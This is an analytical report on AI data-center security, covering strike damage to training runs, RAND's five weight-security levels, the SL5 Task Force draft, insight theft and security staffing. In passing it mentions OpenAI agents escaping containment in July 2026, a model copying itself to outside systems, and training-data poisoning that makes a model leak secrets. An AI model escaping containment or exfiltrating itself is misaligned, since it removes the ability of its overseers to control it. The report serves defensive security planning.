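When a strike destroys a training cluster, the lab loses the work done since the last surviving checkpoint and the time it takes to find other GPUs. For example, a strike might destroy the building 60 days into a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs. If the lab needs six weeks to find and set up replacements and finds only 25,000, all remaining work then takes four times as long.

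| Newest checkpoint stored elsewhere | Work lost | Time to redo it | Wait for GPUs | Extra time for the last 30 days of work | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied every hour | 30 minutes on average | 2 hours | 42 days | 90 days | 132 days |
| Copied once a day | 12 hours on average | 2 days | 42 days | 90 days | 134 days |
| None | 60 days | 240 days | 42 days | 90 days | 372 days |

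If the lab has a recent copy of its training checkpoint elsewhere, it loses little work, and nearly all of the delay comes from the shortage of GPUs. Without that copy, the lab has to redo 144 million GPU-hours of work, which would cost about $1.56 billion at the B300 rental price used earlier. A customer of that size would pay less than the list price, but the loss would still be very large.

Copying checkpoints to another site every hour is practical. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 12 terabytes if the training program stores three four-byte numbers for each parameter, and sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes 16 minutes. The second copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. The lab can encrypt the copy, but then it has to keep the key somewhere the same strike would not destroy.

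If the strike hits only the power supply, the chips survive and the lab can either wait for repairs or move. Moving delays the run by 132 days in this example, so it makes sense only if repairs would take longer. After repairs, the lab would finish the last 30 days of work at full speed.

### What an operator can do, and what only a state can

| Protection | Who can supply it | Use against drones and missiles |
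|---|---|---|
| Guards, fences, cameras and entry control | Operator | None |
| Backup power and cooling | Operator | Helps if the strike hits the outside supply |
| Distance between halls | Operator | Limits what one hit can destroy |
| Copies of data in another region | Operator or customer | Saves the data but not the machines |
| Choice of site | Operator, where the state allows | Can avoid the threat altogether |
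| Blast-resistant or underground halls | Operator, often with state help | Protects the servers better than their power supply |
| Interceptors and jamming | State | Can stop the strike |

Guards and entry control still matter against thieves and anyone who wants to tamper with the chips. But according to WTOP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), these measures are meant to keep out intruders.

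Backup generators can power a data center when the public grid fails, but the UAE fire showed that they don't help when the building is burning. Firefighters will not spray water into a building with live electricity, so they shut the generators off too. Separate halls with separate power supplies would let one keep running while another burns. An operator that expects an attack has to put its halls farther apart. AWS keeps the zones in a region within 100 kilometers of each other, and Iran hit two of them in the UAE.

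Copies of data in another region were the most effective protection in March, and they are also the cheapest. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that AWS leaves customers to make these copies themselves. Some customers cannot send their data abroad because a law or contract requires them to keep it in the country. Governments with such laws could allow encrypted emergency copies in a friendly state.

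Site choice is the operator's strongest protection, but avoiding the Gulf means giving up the land, power and money that governments there offer. Even an operator that stays away from air bases cannot control whether its host country becomes involved in a war.

Only the state can supply air defense, because private companies generally may not shoot down aircraft or jam radio signals, and they cannot buy missile interceptors. The UAE is planning both interceptors and jamming for the redesigned campus, according to Reuters' sources. Interception can still leave damage, as when debris from an intercepted drone slightly damaged a building used by Oracle in Dubai. Officials are also considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, but these would still need power and cooling from outside. In Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*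 (2026), Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said that protection has to include substations, cable routes and every vendor with remote access.

### Degrading a rival's computing capacity

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026), researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, model such attacks as a strategy between states. They treat a country's total computing capacity as a measure of its national power in AI. In their model, that capacity depends on AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, each of which takes a different time to expand. When one runs short, the country invests in more of it, but growth stalls until the new supply arrives.

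A rival can try to lengthen that delay with drones, hacking, economic pressure or propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects they need. The model is symmetrical, so the country under attack has the same options. An attacker therefore gains most by hitting whatever takes longest to replace, which may be a transformer outside the building rather than the chips inside.

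Clancy and Naugle cite the strikes on Amazon as an example of data centers becoming strategic targets. They write that debris from a downed drone damaged the Bahrain facility, whereas Amazon described a drone strike nearby. Debris would mean that the building was damaged even though air defenses had hit the drone.

The model consists of cause-and-effect diagrams, with no equations to estimate how much capacity a strike would remove or how quickly the victim would recover. Clancy and Naugle call it preliminary and plan a numerical simulation. They leave out poisoned training data, tampering in the chip supply chain and improvements that let a model train on fewer chips. They also assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that states will compete over it, and acknowledge that both assumptions are debatable.

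The Gulf strikes support the model's claim that data centers are vulnerable, but they provide less evidence about whether attacking them benefits the attacker. Iran put a whole cloud region out of service for most of a year, but most of the region's customers moved elsewhere, and the United States lost little of its own AI capacity. A strike on a site like Stargate UAE would hurt more, since 100,000 chips are much harder to replace than ordinary cloud servers. But it would hurt the UAE, which leads the project, at least as much as the United States, the rival Iran wants to weaken.

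## RAND's five security levels and what the highest would require

A state that can send drones at a data center can also send hackers or recruit an employee to steal a model, which it could then use. Security specialists often rate protection against thieves, from amateurs to such states, on a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) proposed the scale, based on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies.

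The scale is a proposal with no legal force, and RAND says it is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It covers only the theft of weights, so a drone attack could still destroy the cluster of a lab at SL5.

### Attackers and levels

RAND's team collected 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine groups. They found real cases of the vast majority.

| Group | Ways | Example |
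|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a hidden backdoor in it |
| Going around the access control system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Imitating a model by training on its answers |
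| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment before delivery |
| Working through people | 5 | Bribes and extortion |

The experts then scored how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method against an average technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If a class scored above 1 for a method, RAND put the defense against that method into the level meant for that class. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and above 1 for at least one of the two stronger classes, so the defenses against them begin at SL4 or SL5.

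| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, help from the state |
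| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, help from the state |

RAND's top class of attack operations has 100 times the budget of the class below it, but RAND counts only a handful of such operations. The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of the lower class a year.

### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2. Some measures become steadily stricter:

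| Measure | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the lab keeps weights | Mostly with ordinary cloud providers | Servers only, never laptops | A few central stores on dedicated machines | Physically separate machines | An isolated network or sealed devices |
| Deadline for security updates | Two weeks for staff devices | 7 days for staff devices, 21 for production | 2 and 7 days if critical | As SL3 | As SL3 |
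| Limit on outgoing data | None | None | Software limit for some users, such as 1% of the weights a year | Hardware limit on every connection, such as 5% a year | Also at most 50 GB a month from an isolated network |
| Independent layers of defense | Not specified | Not specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer has failed.

SL1 consists of measures most companies already have, such as two-step logins, antivirus software, access logs and basic training. SL2 requires good industry practice everywhere, plus hardware login keys, outside penetration tests and staff who can respond to a breach at any hour. Most of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested patched monthly or less often, which is too slow even for SL2.

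At SL3, a lab assumes that an attacker may already be inside. It checks employees' backgrounds, requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and searches its data centers for unauthorized devices about once a month. It also hires an elite team to attack its systems and gives them employee logins and access to the code.

At SL4 the lab no longer relies on software or ordinary hardware at the most important points. Requests to the model pass through simple, specialized chips that cannot run other programs. Guards watch every route to the weights, and nobody may bring a phone near the weights. The lab also vets its investors and uses confidential computing if a version that resists physical attacks is available.

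SL5 adds armed guards, a rule that nobody works with the system alone, and bodyguards for senior staff. The lab writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security agencies. If someone loses an encryption key, the data it protects can't be recovered, because attackers could also use any method of recovering the key.

### One insider against the scale

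The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example has two terabytes of weights. RAND warns that models still work decently at four bits per parameter, so an engineer who wanted to sell a copy would need to take only 500 gigabytes.

At SL1, an engineer with legitimate access to the weights can easily steal them, because the lab trusts staff to keep sensitive files on company systems. The log records who opened the weights, but it helps only if someone reads it.

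At SL2, an engineer can't keep the weights on a laptop and has to touch a hardware key at nearly every step, and the lab keeps a record that nobody can edit. But the whole development team still has access to the weights, and RAND says SL2 does not cover insider threats.

SL3 should stop a lone insider from stealing the weights, because nobody can read them directly anymore. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a key executive. As one option, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code they like on a machine that limits output to perhaps one gigabyte per person per month. At that rate, one insider would need about 42 years to take the 500 gigabytes of weights, but all 50 people whom RAND would allow a quota could together take them in ten months.

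The engineer could instead work for a foreign intelligence agency that knows an unpublished flaw in the software enforcing the limit. SL4 is meant to stop this by building the limit into the hardware, for example with a cable that cannot carry more. A limit of 5% of the weights a year would let out 100 gigabytes a year, so stealing the smaller copy would take five years. That is uncomfortably short, and RAND advises calculating the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. The same theft would then take 50 years.

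To get past SL5 security, a state would need several insiders or a physical way around the 50-gigabyte monthly limit on outgoing data. That limit alone would let the smaller copy out in ten months, so the protection comes from requiring several people to approve everything that leaves the isolated network.

### What SL5 would require of a data center

In 2024, RAND considered SL5, its highest security level, impossible to achieve. A lab can isolate a network, but customers have to reach a commercial model over the internet. RAND proposed a sealed device that would hold the weights and answer requests but be physically unable to output the weights, though RAND knew of no working example.

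The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has since worked out what a lab could build. It wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), focuses on measures that take years to prepare. The draft mostly avoids the problem of serving public customers because it is designed to protect a model that the lab uses internally, mainly to automate its own AI research.

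The whole SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. It can link several sites over encrypted lines, each with two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The machines that use the model weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside the network. Each enclave is in one building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. Engineers may not write and run code there interactively.

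**Outgoing data.** Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and the limit holds even if nobody notices an intruder. The method depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output. To save capacity, the lab can remove the model's written reasoning before an answer goes out. With a limit of ten gigabytes a year, a model could send out about 6,800 answers of 1,000 tokens each per day, which would be enough for a research staff but not for a public chatbot.

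Trusted hardware requires an AI chip that keeps the server from reading its memory, encrypts its links to other chips and resists tampering. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's processor for some of this. They urge labs to approach chipmakers early, because new security features take years to design.

The draft sorts employees into five tiers. Only the top tier may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorized people must always be present. The rooms follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence, with radio shielding, double doors and no wireless devices. Private companies cannot investigate people as governments can, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether company vetting would be enough.

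The lab would hold anything from outside, including training data, in a separate area until screening was complete. According to the draft, no current method reliably finds malicious content planted by a skilled attacker.

### The price in speed and money

Training would suffer most where labs now spread it across several sites. Enclaves would not be allowed to connect directly, so larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make training across distant sites infeasible. They speculate that sites could instead exchange results once a day by courier.

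The rule would also prevent a 12-terabyte checkpoint from being sent out over the network every hour to protect a training run from a strike like those in the Gulf. Sending backups by daily courier instead would add only about two days to the 132-day delay in the earlier example.

Research would slow down too. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can object. Thiergart (2025), the Task Force's co-lead, said in the talk *Security* that the strict compartments used in US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that clearances take too long. Many technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data center in the desert.

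Monitoring that works in an ordinary company may be infeasible at the speed of AI traffic, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Stopping a cluster to contain an intruder also wastes expensive computing time.

A cluster of 100,000 B300 chips costs about $26 million a day to rent at the price used earlier. If the restrictions left it idle 5% of the time, the lab would lose about $475 million a year, on top of what it spent on buildings, guards and vetting. The 5% is an assumption, and a customer that size would pay less than list price. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the cost of the strictest measures.

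### Why knowledge is harder to guard

A limit on outgoing data cannot protect an idea that fits in two sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. It keeps the five attacker classes and defines a matching set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

They list 44 ways to get at this knowledge, six of them new:

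- drawing it out of someone in conversation,
- approaching former employees,
- watching the workplace from outside,
- watching it from inside,
- reading over someone's shoulder,
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it knows.

A lab can keep model weights on a few servers, but its engineers need technical knowledge that is spread across code, documents, meetings and their own memories. The lab can't take back what a departing engineer remembers. The 14,000 pages Linwei Ding took from Google were files, so software could have blocked him from copying them.

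Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen technique improves every later model the thief trains, if they have the chips and skill to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a rival whose techniques are a year behind needs about 2.8 times as many chips for the same result, and stealing the newer techniques could remove that gap.

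The main defense is to divide the knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At ISL2, the lab shares sensitive research only with teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with access lists. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the lab controls foreign travel and reviews what staff publish. At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, nobody may work on those compartments remotely, and the lab may house researchers on site.

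This would hinder AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from two areas. Experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the most expensive physical measures were worthwhile, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential. A lab can choose a lower security level for its knowledge than for its weights, and most labs probably should, since the first two levels for protecting insights are inexpensive and close the gaps that even amateurs can exploit.

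### Where the companies stand

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that promised stronger security for models with riskier capabilities. RAND noted in 2024 that such policies did not yet specify concrete security measures. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had implemented more than 100 security controls for its newest model, including early limits on outgoing data, but it did not claim to be safe from the most capable states.

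Outside estimates are scarcer. Thiergart said the same month that no lab's level was public. She guessed that most leading labs had nearly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. She leads a project to raise those levels, but her contacts inside the labs make her better placed than most to judge. OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July 2026 is newer evidence of weak separation in its test systems, but it shows little about how the company stores its weights.

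The companies' policies are voluntary, and the law is less specific than RAND's scale. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law names a RAND level. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US requirement to report these protections to the government, which could become stricter over time.

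US officials are working on more detailed guidance. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at the government's standards institute, NIST (2026), lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the Task Force's draft for SL5. NIST has also released a draft analysis of security in AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The draft's recommendations are voluntary.

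### Objections and replies

Nobody can be sure of keeping out a top state operation. Some of RAND's experts said no system could seriously hinder one, while others thought SL3 would stop every attacker. This disagreement suggests that the upper levels rest more on judgment than measurement. States hide their best methods, so defenders cannot test against them. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most of these operations.

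SL5 can be useful even if it doesn't guarantee protection. If the most capable states can carry out only a handful of top-priority operations, a lab that can be breached only by one of them is protected from all lesser attempts. Hardware limits can also slow a theft, and a thief who needs years to remove a model will probably end up with an outdated one.

RAND's attacker classes may be out of date. Its experts scored attackers in 2024, before OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws on their own. An attacker with $10,000 and a good model may now be able to do what RAND expected of a crime syndicate. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen less wealthy attackers in this way and calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Labs should therefore assume that attackers need less money than the scale lists, and aim for a higher security level than the one meant to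 stop the attackers they fear.

A fixed list of measures can also reward labs for compliance on paper. Exposed Ray clusters, for example, could pass a security scan. RAND concedes that a prescriptive framework may draw attention away from what a particular lab needs. But letting each lab define good security for itself makes it hard for outsiders to compare labs.

Practical testing is RAND's best safeguard against labs meeting its requirements only on paper. At SL4, the lab runs software that continually tries to send itself out to the internet, and people try to smuggle out data by hand. Reviewers test each independent layer separately and count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. Labs that publish their level without such test results deserve little credit for it.

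The objection that tight security would slow safety research is harder to answer. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to learn why it behaves as it does. RAND says that popular software for this work would break the SL3 rules because it gives the user full access to the weights. The Task Force's draft puts such research inside the weight enclaves, where every program must be tested and signed before it runs. A researcher who now tries 20 small ideas in an afternoon might manage one or two there.

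Part of the solution is to run the analysis where the weights are stored and release only the results, which are small. RAND also allows up to 50 people to work freely with the weights on an isolated network at SL3. Safety researchers can use smaller models that don't need such protection, though these may not show the behavior that matters most. The restrictions also improve safety, because thieves can remove a stolen model's safeguards, and many of the measures that stop a spy would also stop a model from copying itself to outside systems.

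SL3 seems worth the delays it causes, since they are modest and insiders are a proven threat. Whether SL5 is worthwhile depends on how valuable the model is. Thiergart and colleagues would let each lab decide which of its models need SL5 protection.

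## How many people security takes, and why

The protections in the earlier cases are mostly easy to describe, such as requiring a login, installing the fix and giving each tenant its own network. Yet some technology companies say that a tenth or more of their staff work on security. The evidence comes mainly from Microsoft and Anthropic, neither of which is a neocloud.

### What the published figures count

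The largest number comes from Microsoft, which said in *Securing our future* (2024) that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide program to fix security weaknesses. It had launched the program ten months earlier, in November 2023, after a China-based group broke into its Exchange Online email service that year to read US government mail, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*.

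The 34,000 figure is a total of working time, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many people contributed. It equals the full-time work of 15% of the company's employees, who number about 228,000. It would also equal the work of 170,000 people if each spent one day a week on security.

The period is unclear too. The April edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. Eleven months is roughly the time between the launch and the first report, so Microsoft was probably repeating the old total. If the same amount of work was instead spread over all 17 months up to April 2025, it averages 22,000 full-time engineers, or just under 10% of staff. The November edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) raised the number to 35,000, and the July 2026 edition gives none.

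Much of this work went into products such as Windows and Microsoft 365, which has little to do with guarding data centers. Microsoft also calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects that claim because Microsoft kept developing its main products, whereas in 2002 it paused development to fix security. That is a fair objection to calling the effort the largest, but it doesn't show that the hours are wrong.

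In *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, written before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company said that around 8% of its staff worked in "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected the share to grow. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expects its third safety level, which should protect model weights from most attackers other than states targeting the company, to need "roughly 5-10% of employees". This share also includes "security-adjacent" work, a term the policy doesn't define. It might cover an engineer who builds the tool researchers use to request access to weights.

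The 5 to 10% staffing figure probably dates from October 2024, because none of the changes Anthropic lists between then and May 2025 concern staffing. Anthropic (2026) describes a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026 and three updates since, but does not mention the figure. The figure is therefore best treated as what Anthropic expected in 2025.

Surveys of ordinary companies usually measure security spending. The *2025 Security Budget Summary Report*, from the security research firm IANS, covers 587 chief information security officers, the executives who run companies' security. On average, security took 10.9% of IT spending and 0.69% of revenue, and 39% of the security budget went to staff. At those rates, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend about $2.7 million a year on security staff. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year, that pays for 13 people, which is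 less than half a percent of the workforce if the company has 3,000 employees.

Another benchmark of large organizations, from a retail and hospitality industry group, puts security spending at 0.75% of revenue but only 5.8% of the IT budget, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*. The surveys roughly agree on security's share of revenue but differ by almost a factor of two on its share of the IT budget, so the IT share is a poor basis for deciding how many people to hire.

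No neocloud appears to have published the size of its security team. CoreWeave says that its team has experience at cloud providers and national laboratories, but gives no number.

| Who | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 and 2025 | Equivalent of 34,000 to 35,000 engineers | Working time across the whole company, including product security |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Around 8% of employees | People in "security-adjacent areas" |
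| Anthropic, 2025 | 5% to 10% of employees | Expected need, including "security-adjacent" work |
| 587 companies, 2025 | 10.9% of IT spending | Money, including software and outsourcing |
| Neoclouds | None published | |

### The argument for a large team

Security teams can be large even though few of their problems are new. The argument goes like this:

1. Most attacks use familiar weaknesses, so defenders already know the remedies.
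2. The remedies have to hold on every machine, for every tenant, after every update.
3. An attacker needs only one lapse.
4. Attacks come at any hour, so the watching never stops.
5. One failure at a provider harms many customers.

The best evidence that the weaknesses are familiar comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations after serious attacks. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations in the year to August 2026 began with an attacker exploiting a public-facing application, exploiting a remote service, sending a deceptive message or misusing a valid account. These methods are old, but the figure doesn't rule out new flaws, since an attacker may well use one against a public-facing application.

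According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers in the cases with autonomous AI tools that the NCSC had recorded since September found systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords. They didn't even use known, unpatched flaws. The NCSC had predicted that until 2027 AI would mostly strengthen existing techniques.

AI also finds new flaws. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* describes governments and companies rushing to update PHP, a programming language vital to 70% of websites, after AI helped find two critical flaws in it. But once a fix is released, the flaw is known, and the remaining work is to install the update everywhere.

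Doing anything correctly on every server is hard. Suppose each server in the 1,024-GPU cluster has 20 settings that matter for security, including those for its BMC, network cards and operating system. The 128 servers then have 2,560 settings. If the operator gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999^2,560, or about 92%. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 250 wrong settings out of 250,000.

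Microsoft's experience with logins is similar. In April 2025, 92% of its employees' everyday accounts used a phishing-resistant login method. The share was 99.6% of employees and devices that November, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported 99.97% of user-device pairs by July 2026. The three measures differ slightly, but applied to 228,000 people they would leave about 18,000, then 900, then 70 without such a login. Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative had 28 objectives in April 2025. Only three had reached their target by July 2026, more than two and a half years after the launch, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

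The calculation for the cluster assumes that errors are independent, but in a well-run cluster they aren't. Software copies the same settings to every server, so a setting is usually right everywhere or wrong everywhere. The amount of security work therefore depends more on how many kinds of machine there are than on how many machines. A neocloud with one server model and one customer has little to check, while one with five generations of chips and 200 tenants has many exceptions. A provider can grow tenfold without hiring ten times as many security staff, as long as it keeps buying the same equipment and refuses special requests.

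One lapse is often enough to let an attacker in, but reaching something valuable usually takes several more. Microsoft says that the most serious failures usually come from several gaps that an attacker can chain together, rather than a single missing control. SemiAnalysis broke into a shared Kubernetes cluster this way. Each additional lapse that an attacker exploits gives the defenders a chance to notice, provided somebody is watching.

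### One post, day and night

A year has 8,760 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week and misses seven weeks for vacation, holidays, sickness and training works 1,800 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes 8,760 / 1,800 = 4.9 people. If each of the three daily shifts overlaps the next by half an hour for a briefing, the post takes 5.2 people.

A small team might have four posts staffed around the clock. Two people would sort alerts, one would have the authority and skill to shut systems down, and one would know the network and the servers. Filling these posts takes about 21 people, not counting managers or the staff who install updates in normal working hours and talk to auditors. At $200,000 each, the 21 people cost $4.2 million a year.

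For a provider with only the 1,024-GPU cluster, that would be about 5% of the $85 million the cluster would earn in a year if always rented out at the B200 price used earlier. For a provider with ten such clusters, it would be half a percent, because four posts can watch ten clusters nearly as well as one if the alerts are good.

The share of staff also falls as a company grows. The same 21 people are 21% of a company with 100 employees, 4% of one with 500 and 0.4% of one with 5,000. A high percentage may therefore only mean that the company is small. Anthropic's 8% in 2024 was probably high partly because the company had far fewer employees than Microsoft but still had a model that wealthy attackers wanted.

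IANS's survey fits this arithmetic. In it, 72% of security chiefs with teams of fewer than ten people said they were somewhat or significantly understaffed, compared with 19% of those with teams of 100 or more. A team of nine can cover one post around the clock and has four people left for everything else. Security chiefs have an interest in saying they need more staff, but that would apply to those with large teams too.

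A provider can avoid night shifts by having software page an on-call engineer. Six engineers can take week-long turns on call while doing their ordinary work during the day, which is much cheaper than staffing nights. Hugging Face and OpenAI both changed their paging rules after the July intrusion. The drawbacks are that the engineer who answers at 3 am is alone and half asleep, and that the arrangement works only if the software detects the attack.

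Outsourcing spreads the cost of staffing a post over many customers. The companies IANS surveyed spent 12% of their security budgets on outsourcing, and smaller ones commonly outsource monitoring. Outsourcing works less well when many customers are attacked at once. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently*, which draws on a Reuters report, describes security firms overwhelmed by client requests in late 2026. The title quotes a group of hackers who told a victim trying to give in to their demands to wait until they had capacity.

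Guards make it hard to compare security headcounts between companies. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock at each of three data centers takes about 31 people. A provider that employs them could truthfully report 52 security staff, of whom only 21 work on computer security. If its landlord employed the guards, the provider would report 21 with the same protection. Published figures would be much more useful if companies separated guards, auditors, people who respond to attacks and engineers who build secure systems.

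### What automation can replace

Microsoft already uses automation to patch about 3 million flaws in containers every month. If a person needed ten minutes for each, the job would take 500,000 hours a month, or more than 3,300 people working full time.

AI is starting to help with work that needs more judgment. Microsoft has built a group of AI agents that examine a cloud service's code, permissions, network and running systems together to find gaps that an attacker could combine. Its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, but it still takes an engineer to identify the wrong ones. Nanos and colleagues report that Google says it has automated the whole process of finding and fixing bugs in its Chrome browser, including one that had been there for 13 years. Few neoclouds have the engineers or models to do the same.

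The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes trials of AI in government cyber defense. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a fixed procedure, with a human expert involved in anything important. This let teams cover more ground while keeping false alarms under control. The UK also plans to build Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

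So far there is little sign that companies have replaced security staff with tools. In IANS's survey, security teams grew by 7% in 2025 while budgets grew by 4%. Teams had grown by 31% in 2022, and IANS attributes the slowdown to tight budgets. Steve Martano, who recruits security executives and advises IANS, says that companies often have money for tools but not for the people to use them fully. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 650 security chiefs, found instead that they were investing in talent over technology. The survey was done with Splunk, which sells security software and would presumably have preferred the opposite answer. Both surveys date from 2025, before this year's much more capable models.

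Budgets may determine how many people work on security before technology does. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) reports that security budgets at 355 companies with over $1 billion in revenue rose by 5% in 2025, compared with 8% the year before. Security's share of their IT spending is shrinking because AI and other infrastructure take a disproportionate share of the new money.

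### How fast a fix has to arrive

CoreWeave's security chief makes the strongest case for automation in a post on the company's website. He writes that the median time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen from days to hours, and that some forecasts for 2026 put it below one hour. At that speed, a fix that arrives after thirty days is too late to stop the first attacks. He wants software to enforce every security decision that a company can write down as a rule. If a server drifts from its approved settings at 3 am, the software should correct it before the operator wakes up.

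This is nearly the opposite of the argument for large teams, since it would remove much of the night shift. It comes from a company that sells the automated platform he recommends, and he cites no source for the fall to hours. In May 2025 the NCSC said the gap between a flaw's publication and its use by criminals had shrunk to days and would almost certainly shrink further, according to Computer Weekly's *UK critical systems at risk from ‘digital divide’ created by AI threats*. A gap of hours would be plausible by now, at least for flaws that are easy to exploit.

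The effect depends on how quickly a provider patches. If it installs updates on a fixed schedule and flaws appear at random times, the average period during which attackers can use a flaw is easy to calculate:

| Updates installed | Attackers need five days | Attackers need one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 10 days | 15 days |
| Weekly | 7 hours | 3.5 days |
| Daily | None | 11 hours |

Faster attacks do the most harm to providers that patch often. A provider that patches weekly used to be almost safe, but is now exposed for half of every week in which a serious flaw appears. One that patches monthly was already exposed for a third of the time and is only somewhat worse off.

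Even daily patching works only if defenders hear about a flaw in time. Nanos and colleagues doubt that they will, because a new AI model usually becomes available to everyone at once. If it can find a bug for one researcher, it can probably find the same bug for others, and an entry in the public catalog takes at least a week to appear.

Rushing updates is risky too. TechRadar attributes a series of outages in November 2026, which affected Microsoft services, banks and US air traffic control, to hurried updates. On a GPU cluster, a bad driver update can stop a training run that costs a quarter of a million dollars a day. Automation makes this worse because it can install the same faulty update on every server within minutes. The usual precaution is to update a few servers first and watch them for some hours, but this leaves the other servers unpatched during the hours when attackers are expected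 to act.

The security chief is right that a provider needs protection that holds while it patches, such as a boundary between tenants that doesn't depend on the server's software. CoreWeave uses DPUs for this. But his claim that a misconfiguration cannot weaken that boundary is too strong, because Nvidia ships DPUs in a mode that trusts the server's administrator, and someone has to change that setting.

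Faster patching probably won't reduce staff numbers by much. It replaces people who install updates with people who write, test and supervise the software that installs them, who are harder to hire. It also doesn't fix the weak passwords and forgotten systems that the NCSC saw attackers using this autumn. To deal with those, a provider needs a complete list of the systems it runs and someone whose job is to keep that list complete.

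### Providers that invest little

A failure at a GPU cloud can expose dozens of customers at once. Customers therefore have good reason to want a large security team, but the provider has reason to pay for one only if it bears the loss. Omdia (2026), a technology consultancy, audited 50 neoclouds and found that over a third minimize their liability in their contracts. A provider that owes its customers little after a breach saves $4.2 million a year by doing without the four posts, while its customers carry the risk.

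Omdia also found that 43% of the neoclouds (21 or 22 companies) were trying to hire network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps. The figure combines two jobs, so the number that lacked security staff in particular is unknown. Hiring is also not a clear sign of neglect, because a company that advertises for a security engineer at least knows that it needs one, and some of the other 57% may be worse off. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that neoclouds generally devote a large share of their staff to security.

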